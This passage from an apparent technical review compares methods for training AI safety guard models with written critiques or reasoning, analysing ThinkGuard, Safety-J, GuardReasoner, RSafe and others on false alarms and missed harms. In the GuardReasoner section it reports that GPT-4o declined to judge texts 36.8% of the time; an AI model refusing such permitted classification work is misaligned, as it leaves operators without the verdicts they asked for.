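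Sreedhar and colleagues filtered traces with a set of rules and with a language model that judged the quality of each trace. The rules used text patterns to catch overthinking and mentions of the label, and a program to find repeated runs of words. The researchers regenerated traces and repeated the cycle of reading and filtering, so a fault that someone noticed while reading could become a new rule. A developer could copy this method without much work, because reading 100 critiques takes a day or two at most.

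They don't report how many traces failed or what instructions the judge received. They also didn't train a guard on the unfiltered traces, so the benefit of filtering is plausible but unmeasured. They acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't thoroughly analyze whether the traces were correct. Rules can't check whether a trace is correct. A rule against mentioning the given label would reject the fare-evasion explanation, but the explanation would pass if the teacher removed that mention and kept the point about confrontations.

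The judge should therefore check the content. It can compare each fact in the critique with the conversation, then check whether the facts fit the policy's definition of each category the critique cites. It can also read the critique with the label removed and guess the label. If the guess is wrong or uncertain, the critique doesn't support its label. The judge should be a different model from the teacher, because a model may approve of its own mistakes. People should still read a sample of the critiques the judge accepts.

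The filter can also change the balance between false alarms and missed harms. If it rejects more critiques of benign look-alikes than of obvious harm, the guard will train on many explanations of why text is dangerous and few of why alarming text is safe. Counting rejections separately for safe and unsafe examples, and for look-alikes and disguised requests, would help reveal such an imbalance.

### A poor critique and a good one

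Take this invented request, which is harmless but has the vocabulary of an overdose:

> Text: My grandmother keeps forgetting that she has taken her sleeping pills. How many would be dangerous?
>
> Safety assessment: safe

A poor critique only points to the alarming words:

> Explanation: The text mentions a dangerous number of sleeping pills, but the request is safe.

If "safe" became "unsafe" and "but" became "so", this explanation would read just as well. It leaves out the grandmother's forgetfulness, which is the detail that makes the question innocent. A good critique covers the user's intent, the likely use of the answer and the part of the policy that the text fails to meet:

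> Explanation: The user is worried that a forgetful grandmother will take a second dose by accident. The answer would help the user decide when to call a doctor and whether to lock the pills away. The self-harm clause covers help for people who want to hurt themselves, and nobody in the text wants to. The request would be unsafe if the user asked how to give her the pills without her noticing.

The last sentence is meant to prevent missed harms. Without it, the guard might learn to treat any question about pills as safe if the question mentions a forgetful relative.

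The critique can't prove what the user intends, since someone who meant to harm the grandmother could write the same words. The teacher should therefore rely on what the text contains. A teacher that is given the label "safe" may add an unsupported detail, such as that the user is a nurse, and a guard that learns to make up innocent details about users will pass harmful requests.

The case for the longer critique so far rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Sreedhar and colleagues compared good and poor critiques of the same examples, so their results can't show how much critique quality matters. Wen and colleagues did find that training with critiques gave a higher average F1 than training on labels alone.

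### Shorter and stricter forms

An explanation can take forms other than a paragraph. The table shows four forms for the question about sleeping pills and what a simple program could check in each.

| Form | Explanation of the "safe" label | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | the four sentences above | length, repetition, mention of the label |
| One sentence | "The user wants to protect a forgetful relative from an accidental second dose." | length, mention of the label |
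| Policy clause and fact | "Self-harm: not met. The grandmother 'keeps forgetting' her pills." | whether the clause exists and the quoted words are in the text |
| Marked words | no word marked as harmful | whether the marked words are in the text |

Free-text critiques can explain intent and context, but they can also contain padding and invented details. Sreedhar and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to rephrase or summarise its traces, which averaged 15 sentences, in one to ten sentences. The one-sentence traces averaged about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 300 for the full ones. Guards trained on the one-sentence traces did about as well on standard safety tests as those trained on the full traces, but worse on custom policies. Longer explanations may be more useful when a guard has to apply rules it hasn't seen before.

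Pairing a policy clause with a fact from the conversation makes it easier to spot a category that has been stretched to fit. In the fare-evasion case, the teacher would have had to quote something violent from a conversation that contained nothing violent. ThinkGuard's format has separate fields for the categories and the explanation, so a teacher can fill in both without connecting them. Neither of the two papers tested the paired form. It is probably the easiest to audit, but it could push the teacher to ignore context that no clause mentions.

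Marked words are the most compact form of critique. Islam and Surdeanu created a dataset of them for LEG, the small guard model in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They sent each prompt to GPT-4o-mini twice, asking once why it was considered safe and once why it was considered unsafe, so one of the two questions always rested on a false assumption. Each time, they also asked for the words behind the judgement. They kept only the words that appeared in both answers, and only if the model gave the correct verdict both times.

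For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, the first answer listed "hack into" and "steal personal data". The second listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". The final marks were "hack" and "steal personal data".

This method checks the teacher's output against the label without showing the teacher the label. It produced marks for 65.7% of the examples in Aegis 2.0, 66.7% in WildGuardMix and 85.8% in ToxicChat. The other examples kept their safety labels but had no marks. Benign look-alikes are probably more likely than ordinary questions to go unmarked, because a model can easily be led to judge them unsafe. Marks may therefore be missing where they would help most to prevent false alarms.

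To check the data, one expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each test set. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54 on Aegis 2.0, 0.55 on WildGuardMix and 0.44 on ToxicChat. Most disagreements were about where a phrase ends. For example, the model might mark "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone". The longer phrase is more useful to a guard because it also has to handle questions about killing a computer process.

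Islam and Surdeanu also trained guards on the labels alone and compared them with LEG. LEG had the higher F1 in all nine pairings of a training set and a test set with a 304-million-parameter model, but in only five with an 86-million-parameter model. LEG's training loss had other changes besides the marked words, so the marked words may not account for all of the improvement. When the smaller LEG model was both trained and tested on ToxicChat, it caught 89.5% of harmful prompts, but 46% of the prompts it flagged were benign.

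Adding more marks barely affected the verdicts. On Aegis 2.0, the smaller model's verdicts had an F1 of 86.9 with marks on 20% of the examples and 86.6 with all the available marks, although its own marking improved from 73.9 to 76.6. If the same is true of written critiques, a team could pay for careful ones on a fifth of its data and use plain labels for the rest.

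## Training the guard to give the label first and the critique second

A guard can be trained to give its label first and then a critique explaining it, so an operator who needs only the label can stop the output there. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SAFETY-J*, and Wen and colleagues, with ThinkGuard, found that training on critiques can improve the label even when the critique comes after it. In both projects, the average gain over label-only training was two to three points. Neither project reported how much of the gain came from fewer false alarms and how much from fewer missed harms.

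### How Wen and colleagues trained ThinkGuard

ThinkGuard started as Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned all of its weights for four passes through a dataset of up to 15,000 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, each with a critique from a teacher model that was given the correct label.

Each training example is a two-turn conversation in which the guard gives its verdict in the first turn and explains it in the second. A language model writes from left to right, so the verdict is the same whether or not an explanation follows. The probability of "unsafe" can still serve as a score, as it did in the original Llama Guard. On the released model's page, Wen and colleagues show the verdict, categories and explanation in a single output, which an operator could cut off after the categories. Their prompt covers only the assistant's last message, so ThinkGuard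 is mainly an output guard.

During training, the guard assigns a probability to each token of the correct output. The loss for a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is zero when the guard is certain of the right token and grows as the probability falls. Wen and colleagues add two losses:

> label loss = −log P(label | request, answer)
>
> critique loss = −Σ log P(next critique token | request, answer, label, earlier critique tokens)
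>
> total loss = label loss + critique loss

The sum equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the label and critique together. Ordinary fine-tuning computes the same quantity when the target text is the label followed by the critique, so the method needs no special code. The printed formula has no separate term for the categories, although the guard outputs them between the label and the critique.

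The critique loss is conditioned on the correct label, so in training the guard always writes its critique after that label, even for examples it would have misclassified. It learns to justify correct labels but isn't trained to identify wrong ones. When it gives a wrong label in use, it will probably write a critique that justifies that label.

### How a critique can change a label that comes before it

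The guard writes the critique after the label, so the critique can affect labels only through training. The guard uses one set of weights to turn each word of the input into a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. Both the label and the critique depend on these numbers. When the guard predicts a critique badly, training adjusts the weights that produce these numbers, which also affects later labels.

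In the burglary example from the first section, the words "windows" and "alarm" might be enough to predict the label. To predict a critique about entering a neighbour's home while she is away, the guard also needs to record whose house it is and that the owner will be away. The label can then depend on those facts too.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this kind of training outside safety. They fine-tuned three small language models on three sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, with explanations from a larger model. In all nine combinations of model and question set, training with explanations after the answer gave higher accuracy than training with explanations before it, and both did better than training on answers alone. For GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA, one of the sets, accuracy was 63.1% with answers alone, 67.2%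 with explanations first and 70.9% with explanations last.

Wadhwa and colleagues also looked at how early the right answer appears inside GPT-2, which processes text in a series of layers. For 80% of the questions that every version answered correctly, the version trained with explanations after the answers gave the right answer a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 onwards. The version trained on answers alone did not reach that level until layer 44. One would expect this if the explanations had improved how the model processes the question.

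However, explanations placed after the answer didn't have to make sense. When Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words in them, GPT-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell only from 70.9% to 69.6%, compared with a fall from 67.2% to 34.6% when they shuffled explanations placed before the answer. A few words that strongly influenced the answer worked about as well as a full explanation. Words chosen with Word2Vec, an older method of representing words as numbers, gave almost no gain.

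Explanations placed after the answer seem to help by pairing it with the important words, and the argument connecting those words may add little. If guards learn the same way, a critique of the question about sleeping pills would improve the labels mainly because it contains words such as "forgetful" and "second dose". A clumsy critique with the same words might work nearly as well. This is uncertain because the models tested were smaller than most guards and none of the questions were about safety.

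### A few label tokens against a hundred critique tokens

The critique is much longer than the label, so it makes up most of the loss. Suppose that the label is one token, the critique is 100 tokens, and the guard gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. Each token then has a loss of 0.69, and the label contributes about 1% of the total. Raising the correct label's probability to 1 would reduce the total by 0.69, while raising every critique token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 would reduce it by about 2.0. Training can therefore appear to go well because the loss is falling, even if the guard is only getting better at writing critiques and still gives the same wrong labels.

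In Wen and colleagues' formula, the label loss is as large as in label-only training, but it has a smaller share of each update to the weights. They used AdamW, a training algorithm that scales down the step for any weight that has recently received large gradients (the signals that show which way to change the weight). Large gradients from the critique therefore leave less of the step for the label. Many training programs also average the loss over all output tokens, which gives a one-token label the same 1% share.

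The label's small share of the total loss isn't always a disadvantage. Once a guard labels most of its training examples correctly and with confidence, the label loss is close to zero and the guard can learn little more from it. The critique still provides a signal, and it may discourage the guard from memorising labels. However, counting false alarms and missed harms on examples kept out of training is a better way to decide when to stop than tracking the total loss, which mostly measures how well the guard predicts the critique.

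The developer can also reduce the weight of the critique. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), an earlier paper on training small models with explanations, multiplies the explanation loss by a factor λ:

> total loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss

ThinkGuard's formula amounts to setting λ to 1. In the example above, a λ of 0.01 would give the label and the critique equal weight. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* also keeps the two outputs separate. It adds a prefix to the input to select either the label or the explanation, so the model never has to write both.

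*Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates the outputs further by giving the model two heads, which are final layers that turn its internal numbers into an output. One head predicts the label, and the other learns to reproduce the teacher's explanations. Training uses a weighted sum of the two losses, as it did for ARBITER, and the explanation head is turned off when the model is in use. Wen and colleagues report results only for the unweighted sum, so it is unclear whether a smaller weight on the critique loss would have improved ThinkGuard's labels.

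### ThinkGuard compared with label-only training

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 without critiques, as a control. The control still names the violated categories and leaves out only the explanation, so the difference between it and ThinkGuard is the best available estimate of what the critiques added.

| Test set | F1, untuned | F1, label-only | F1, ThinkGuard | AUPRC, label-only | AUPRC, ThinkGuard |
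|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 64.5 | 83.7 | 82.3 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| ToxicChat | 43.4 | 56.0 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 77.2 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 79.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 72.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| Average as printed | 64.4 | 72.3 | 74.8 | 76.8 | 79.1 |

ThinkGuard's four F1 scores actually average 75.0, so its lead over the control is 2.5 points as printed and 2.7 when recalculated.

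On BeaverTails, which supplied the training examples, F1 was 1.4 points lower with critiques. The whole gain came from ToxicChat, where F1 was 7.5 points higher, and WildGuardMix, where it was 4.9 points higher. On OpenAI Moderation, the label-only guard scored 0.2 points higher than ThinkGuard, although Wen and colleagues write that it struggled there. The untuned model scored higher than both.

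Critiques may therefore help a guard with text unlike its training data, which is what an operator would want from them. The evidence is thin because only two of the three unfamiliar test sets show a gain, and Wen and colleagues give one score per guard, without repeated training runs to show how much scores vary by chance.

The AUPRC figures make the gains on those two sets more convincing. If training had only made the guard flag more text, its AUPRC would have stayed the same. ThinkGuard's AUPRC was 6.2 points higher than the control's on ToxicChat and 4.3 points higher on WildGuardMix, so its scores seem to separate harmful from benign text better. The two guards had nearly the same AUPRC on BeaverTails.

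The abstract reports larger gains on BeaverTails, of 16.1 points in accuracy and 27.0 in macro F1, over the untuned model. Over the control, the gains are 2.1 and 1.0 points. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each harm category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Guard on BeaverTails | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, untuned | 65.2 | 49.4 |
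| Label-only | 79.1 | 75.4 |
| ThinkGuard | 81.2 | 76.4 |

Training on the labels alone thus produced nearly 14 of the 16 points gained in accuracy and 26 of the 27 gained in macro F1. This is unsurprising because Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on a different list of categories. Wen and colleagues also found that the untuned model sometimes failed to give a clear verdict, and that label-only training fixed this.

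The ThinkGuard paper describes the advantage of critiques as growing with the amount of data. It reports that, on BeaverTails, ThinkGuard led slightly with 3,000 and 6,000 examples and by more beyond 9,000. With 15,000 examples, however, the label-only guard had the higher F1, and ThinkGuard led only in macro F1, by a small margin.

### Label first or critique first

Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the guard that wrote the critique before the label and tested them on BeaverTails. The table also includes the label-only control.

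| Training | Accuracy | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 examples, critique first | 67.2 | 71.0 | 60.9 |
| 9,000 examples, label first | 69.9 | 69.9 | 62.6 |
| 15,000 examples, label only | 79.1 | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| 15,000 examples, critique first | 78.1 | 81.7 | 69.3 |
| 15,000 examples, label first (ThinkGuard) | 81.2 | 82.3 | 76.4 |

With 15,000 training examples, putting the label first gave better results than putting the critique first on every measure, most clearly on macro F1. With 9,000, it gave higher accuracy and macro F1, but F1 was 1.1 points lower, so Wen and colleagues' claim that label first "consistently outperforms" critique first is too strong. The amount of data mattered more than the order, since the extra 6,000 examples raised F1 by more than 10 points with either order.

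In this experiment, the guard that wrote its critique before the label also scored lower on all three measures than the control trained on labels without critiques.

The teachers' knowledge of the labels may be part of the cause. A critique written to justify "unsafe" makes that label easy to predict, so during training, a guard that reads the critique first can get the label right without studying the request. In use, the guard has to rely on its own critique, which may be wrong. A guard that gives the label first can't take this shortcut, because it has to predict the label from the request and the answer alone.

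Wen and colleagues don't report the order test for ToxicChat or WildGuardMix, the two datasets on which critiques helped most. Giving the critique first might work better or worse there than giving the label first.

### Whether ThinkGuard is more cautious

Wen and colleagues claim in the subtitle of the ThinkGuard paper that slow thinking leads to "cautious guardrails", which should mean fewer missed harms. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that ThinkGuard could restrict benign inputs too much, but they report neither its false positive rate nor its recall.

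ThinkGuard's gain on ToxicChat could have come from fewer false alarms or fewer missed harms. Suppose the label-only guard caught 70% of the 362 harmful prompts in the usual test set. Its F1 of 56.0 would then imply about 289 false alarms. ThinkGuard could have reached 63.5 by cutting the false alarms to about 182 while catching the same harmful prompts, or by catching 50 more harmful prompts with the same number of false alarms.

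On BeaverTails, ThinkGuard has higher accuracy but lower F1 than the control. If both figures counted only safe and unsafe verdicts, ThinkGuard would have about 10 more missed harms and 12 fewer false alarms than the control in every 100 exchanges, which would make it the less cautious guard.

The same calculation fails for GPT-4o. To have an accuracy of 61.4 and an F1 of 77.3, it would have to correctly flag 66 of every 100 exchanges as harmful, but only about 57 of every 100 are harmful in the BeaverTails test set that Liu and colleagues describe. So the two figures can't both be plain scores for safe and unsafe verdicts.

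The likely reason is that Wen and colleagues count category errors on BeaverTails. A guard that correctly flags a harmful answer but names the wrong category can lose credit, even though the mistake matters little to an operator who blocks everything unsafe. The score therefore combines these errors with missed harms. According to the released model's page, the other three test sets are scored only on the safe or unsafe verdict, but Wen and colleagues give no accuracy figures for them.

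Category scoring also distorts the comparison with WildGuard, which doesn't name categories. Wen and colleagues counted its BeaverTails verdicts as correct whenever the safe or unsafe label was right, a more lenient standard than they applied to the other guards. WildGuard's accuracy of 80.6 therefore can't be compared with ThinkGuard's 81.2. On WildGuardMix, where the same standard applied to both, ThinkGuard scored 78.7 and WildGuard 74.9, even though WildGuard's training data came from that collection.

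The comparison with the untuned model is also weak evidence of better judgement. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both error rates for 18 guards, not including ThinkGuard, and found that the version of Llama Guard 3 that ThinkGuard is built on misses harmful text far more often than it flags safe text. Almost any training that makes such a model flag more text will raise its F1 on a test set with many harmful examples.

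It takes little effort to report enough for readers to calculate both missed harms and false alarms. For ShieldLM, which also gives its label first, Zhang and colleagues reported separate F1 scores for safe and unsafe responses. Their test set has 550 safe and 585 unsafe responses and no category scoring. These figures imply that ShieldLM caught about 91% of the unsafe responses and flagged about 13% of the safe ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that the explanations contributed to ShieldLM's overall performance.

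### The earlier test in Safety-J

Liu and colleagues had compared the same three kinds of training the year before ThinkGuard. Their guard, Safety-J, judges an assistant's response in English or Chinese and then explains its verdict. They built it from InternLM2-7B-Chat, a general model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on 19,030 pairs of a request and a response. About 40% of the pairs came from BeaverTails. The rest included Chinese safety data, ordinary requests from a general-purpose dataset, and 4,363 examples generated to fill gaps on subjects such as politics.

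Three people checked the safety labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. Two large models, one for each language, received the labels and wrote the critiques. Liu and colleagues then removed the roughly 3% of examples in which the critique contradicted the label or broke the required format.

They retrained the first version of Safety-J twice, once without critiques and once with the critiques before the labels. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

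| Test set | Responses | Accuracy, label first | Change without critiques | Change with critiques first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 84.3 | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| DiaSafety | 1,094 | 70.1 | −3.4 | −6.2 |
| Jade | 2,000 | 98.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Flames | 300 | 68.0 | −3.7 | −1.7 |
| WildSafety | 860 | 92.2 | −2.1 | −1.0 |

DiaSafety consists of replies in English conversations, mostly to Reddit posts. Jade and Flames are in Chinese, and WildSafety comes from everyday ChatGPT conversations that might raise safety problems.

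Training without the critiques lowered accuracy on all five sets, by 2.2 points on average. The largest drop, on Flames, amounts to only 11 responses, but the drop on DiaSafety amounts to 37. As with ThinkGuard, the critiques helped more on some unfamiliar material than on BeaverTails. The untuned model averaged 71.8%, training on labels alone raised this to about 80.4%, and adding critiques raised it to 82.6%. Labels thus account for about four-fifths of the improvement, compared with about three-quarters of ThinkGuard's improvement in average F1.

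The two projects' results agree less about order. Safety-J's accuracy also fell on every dataset when critiques came first, by 2.0 points on average, but DiaSafety accounted for two-thirds of the combined loss. On BeaverTails, Flames and WildSafety, putting critiques first still gave higher accuracy than using none. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model finds the crucial information more easily when the label comes first, but they don't test this explanation. They also report only accuracy for these comparisons, so the effect on false alarms and missed harms is unknown here too.

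Liu and colleagues then tried to improve the critiques with three rounds of preference training. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred one. Each round had four steps:

1. The two best versions of Safety-J so far write new critiques for the training examples.
2. A larger model splits critiques into single claims, then checks whether the claims are correct and how many claims from a human-written critique they cover.
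3. The version with the better results on 300 validation examples supplies the preferred critiques, and the other version supplies the rejected ones.
4. The better version trains on these pairs and becomes the next Safety-J.

The method ranks whole versions of the model, so a preferred critique may be worse than the rejected one it is paired with. It also left most verdicts unchanged. Between the first version and the fifth, accuracy changed by no more than half a point on BeaverTails, Jade and WildSafety. It rose from 70.1% to 71.4% on DiaSafety and from 68.0% to 74.0% on Flames, where the gain was 18 more correct verdicts out of 300.

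The critiques themselves improved more. The share of human-written claims they covered rose most before any preference training, when Liu and colleagues showed the teachers one detailed expert critique and had them write the training critiques again. This was much simpler than three rounds of preference training.

Better critiques also helped repair unsafe answers, which benefits operators who have such answers revised but not those who only block them. Liu and colleagues took 100 answers from a Chinese assistant, 42 of them safe, and had the assistant revise them using Safety-J's critiques. The number of safe answers rose to 61 with critiques from Safety-J's first version and to 78 with critiques from its fifth.

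## Training the guard to reason before it gives the label

ThinkGuard and Safety-J give the label first, so an operator can cut off the explanation without changing any verdict. When a guard reasons first, the label comes last and depends on what the guard has just written. The two formats split the same output in opposite orders:

> label first: P(label | request) × P(critique | request, label)
>
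> reasoning first: P(reasoning | request) × P(label | request, reasoning)

A reasoning-first guard has to write out its reasoning on every call before it gives the label, whereas a label-first guard can give the label without writing any reasoning.

It can also reach different verdicts on the same request. Given the question about the grandmother's sleeping pills, it might start from her forgetfulness and end at "safe", or start from the word "dangerous" and end at "unsafe". Its overall probability of "unsafe" is a weighted sum over everything it might write:

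> P(unsafe | request) = Σ P(reasoning | request) × P(unsafe | request, reasoning)

Each call samples one piece of reasoning from this sum, so a borderline request may raise a false alarm on one call and pass on the next. Setting the temperature to zero makes the verdict repeatable but not more accurate. Reasoning first is meant to help the guard check the request against the policy, or recognize a disguised request, before it gives a label.

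### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in two stages. (A different group wrote Safety-J.) The guard judges whether the request is harmful, whether the assistant refused, and whether the answer is harmful.

For the first stage, GPT-4o received examples from WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and the first Aegis dataset, together with their correct labels. It wrote the reasoning that leads to those labels, in steps as small as possible. The result was 127,544 examples with an average of 3.6 steps each. The guard then learned to write the reasoning and the labels:

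> loss = −log P(reasoning, labels | instruction, request, answer)

The second stage uses the fact that the guard's verdicts vary:

1. The guard judges each training example several times at a temperature of 1.
2. Examples with both correct and incorrect verdicts count as hard, and the others drop out.
3. For each hard example, the program pairs one correct output with one incorrect output, including the reasoning in both.
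4. The guard trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, the method used for Safety-J.

To find more hard examples, Liu and colleagues trained three more guards on different parts of the data and added the examples on which those guards wavered. This gave about 15,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. The loss for one pair is:

> loss = −α log σ(A − B)
>
> A = β log [P(correct output) / P_old(correct output)]
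>
> B = β log [P(incorrect output) / P_old(incorrect output)]

P_old is the probability under the guard from the first stage. A is positive if the new guard is more likely than the old one to write the correct output, and B is positive if it is more likely to write the incorrect one. The logistic function σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as A rises above B. The constant β, set to 0.01, controls how close the new guard stays to the old one. The weight α runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for examples that the guard got wrong more often.

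This weight doesn't distinguish between false alarms and missed harms. The second stage also leaves out every example that the guards always get wrong, because there is no correct output to prefer. That keeps out some mislabelled examples, but the guard also can't learn from the harms it never catches.

Another way to find hard examples is to look for disagreement between labellers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, built guards that check the reasoning an assistant writes before its answer, which most guards do not check. Three large models labelled each training example. The guards first learned from the examples on which all three agreed, then had preference training on the disputed ones. Selecting examples by disagreement means that the second stage can include even those the guard always gets wrong. The main reported result is an F1 of 91.8% on the project's own test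 set, and F1 again combines false alarms and missed harms in one score.

### How much GuardReasoner gained from reasoning

The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 84.1 over the three tasks, compared with 63.3 for Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model. More than half of this 20.8-point lead comes from detecting refusals, a task Llama Guard 3 was not built for. On harmful requests and harmful answers alone, the average lead is 14.4 points.

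GuardReasoner also scored 5.5 points higher than its teacher, GPT-4o, which averaged 78.6 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning (the abstract gives the difference as 5.74, probably because two digits were swapped). However, commercial models often declined to judge a text, and Liu and colleagues counted each refusal as a verdict of "harmful" or "refused". Without the reasoning prompt, GPT-4o declined 36.8% of the time. Some of the false alarms that lowered its score may therefore be refusals to do the task.

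Comparisons with guards trained only on labels are more useful for judging what the reasoning added. Liu and colleagues trained two such controls for each model size, one on WildGuardMix alone and one on all four datasets. These are the F1 scores for the largest model:

| Training | Requests | Answers | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuardMix | 74.3 | 74.7 | 87.7 | 78.9 |
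| Labels only, four datasets | 66.1 | 79.8 | 56.6 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning, first stage | 80.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
| Reasoning, both stages | 81.1 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 84.0 |

The first stage beats the natural comparison, a control trained on the same four datasets, by 15.9 points, but something seems to have gone wrong with this control. Its F1 for refusals was 31 points lower than the F1 of the control trained on less data, possibly because the added datasets were not made for detecting refusals. On harmful answers, where the control did well, reasoning added only 0.3 points.

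A more cautious estimate uses whichever control did better on each task at each model size. By that estimate, the first stage gains an average of 2.2 points across nine comparisons, but loses in two of them. ThinkGuard and Safety-J, which don't have to write anything before the label, gained about as much from critiques. Preference training added another 0.7 to 1.0 points to the average, depending on model size.

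Liu and colleagues report F1 throughout and never separate false alarms from missed harms. They also report AUPRC on two test sets. On BeaverTails, their largest model reached 91.1 and ThinkGuard's label-only control reached 91.0, although the two teams may have scored the set differently.

Some of GuardReasoner's apparent errors were mistakes in the test labels. After three annotators relabelled a sample of its errors, the largest model's F1 on requests rose from 81.1 to 89.9. This gain is overstated because the annotators read the guard's verdicts and explanations before relabelling, and they didn't review cases in which the guard agreed with a wrong label. The same corrections raised Llama Guard 3's F1 by only 0.9 points.

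### RSafe learns from the verdict alone

GuardReasoner needs a teacher to write 127,544 pieces of reasoning. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, used none. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, gave it a policy with 18 categories and told it to reason step by step before answering "safe" or "unsafe". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers on about 10,000 public examples. The reward has two parts:

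> reward = α × format + (1 − α) × accuracy

The format score is 1 if the output has marked-off reasoning followed by an answer, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy score is 1 if the answer is correct and the format is right. The reward does not measure the quality of the reasoning.

The guard makes several attempts at each request, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose α is 0.1 and the guard makes four attempts in the right format, three of them correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.775. Training makes the correct attempts more likely because each is 0.225 above the average, and the wrong one less likely because it is 0.675 below. A separate penalty keeps the guard close to the original model.

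If all four attempts had earned the same reward, none would have differed from the average, and the guard would have learned nothing from that request. Reinforcement learning, like GuardReasoner's second stage, therefore depends on requests that the guard gets right only some of the time.

Zheng and colleagues don't report the two errors separately, but they give both accuracy and F1, which is enough to work out how each error changed. As shares of all the texts in a test set:

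> errors = 1 − accuracy
>
> harmful texts caught = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1))

If one version of a guard catches more harmful texts than another, it misses that many fewer, and any remaining difference in their total errors must come from false alarms. The table compares RSafe with a version without reasoning in this way. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores.

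| Test set | F1 without reasoning | F1 of RSafe | Change in harms caught per 100 texts | Change in false alarms per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.652 | 0.728 | +1 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.780 | 0.764 | +1 | +4 |
| Aegis | 0.815 | 0.849 | +4 | +1 |
| SafeRLHF (answers) | 0.846 | 0.921 | +7 | 0 |
| BeaverTails (answers) | 0.720 | 0.832 | +10 | 0 |
| XSTest (answers) | 0.474 | 0.816 | 0 | −12 |

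Reasoning mostly reduced missed harms, except on XSTest, where it greatly reduced false alarms on answers to harmless questions that contain alarming words. On OpenAI Moderation, reasoning made the guard worse, because it raised 3.6 more false alarms per 100 texts but caught only 1.3 more harms. The overall pattern is encouraging, but Zheng and colleagues give only one score for each version, so chance may explain the smaller differences.

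By the same calculation, adding reinforcement learning to a version that already reasoned reduced both false alarms and missed harms on BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. On XSTest, it removed about 20 false alarms per 100 answers.

### RSafe on unfamiliar harms

Zheng and colleagues argue that a guard that reasons about a policy can apply it to harms it hasn't seen. In one of their examples, a user wants to live secretly in an abandoned ski lodge to avoid paying rent. Google's guard, ShieldGemma, labeled the request safe. It had learned only four categories of harm, none of which covers trespassing.

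For a broader test, they used WildGuardTest, which was not part of RSafe's training data. They ran RSafe with its own policy and again with the test set's list of harms:

| Guard | F1, all prompts | F1, disguised | F1, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.772 | 0.609 | 0.872 |
| RSafe, own policy | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.845 |
| RSafe, test set's policy | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.899 |

With its own policy, RSafe only tied with Llama Guard overall. It did better on disguised requests and worse on plain ones. Giving RSafe the test set's policy improved every score, but no other guard received that policy, even though Llama Guard can also take a policy as input. The experiment has no version of RSafe without reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning improved RSafe's results.

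The new policy seems to have worked best on plain requests, where RSafe caught about four more harms per 100 prompts with almost no extra false alarms. On disguised requests, it also caught about four more harms per 100 prompts, but raised about three more false alarms. These estimates come from the separate accuracy scores for the two groups, because the overall accuracy of 0.845 is lower than those scores imply and may be a misprint.

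### Nvidia's comparison on one base model

Sreedhar and colleagues at Nvidia ran the cleanest comparison of label-only training and reasoning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B twice, once on WildGuardMix labels alone and once on the same data with filtered reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 added. The first column shows F1 scores on standard safety tests, and the second shows F1 scores on tests with custom policies.

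| Training | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Reasoning, all examples | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Reasoning, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Both modes, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| Both modes, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Reasoning, then hard examples again | 0.848 | 0.875 |

On the standard tests, reasoning raised average F1 by 0.009, which is small but larger than the variation between runs of the same guard (a standard deviation below 0.005). It helped on only four of the nine tests. F1 rose by 0.069 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.059 on XSTest answers, but it fell by an average of 0.007 across the other seven. An operator whose traffic resembles those seven might gain nothing.

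Sreedhar and colleagues report only F1, so for most tests we can't separate false alarms from missed harms. SimpleSafetyTests is an exception because it contains only harmful prompts. F1 there fell from 1.000 without reasoning to 0.990 with it, which means the guard went from catching all 100 prompts to missing about two. The difference is tiny, but it counts against adding reasoning to catch severe harms.

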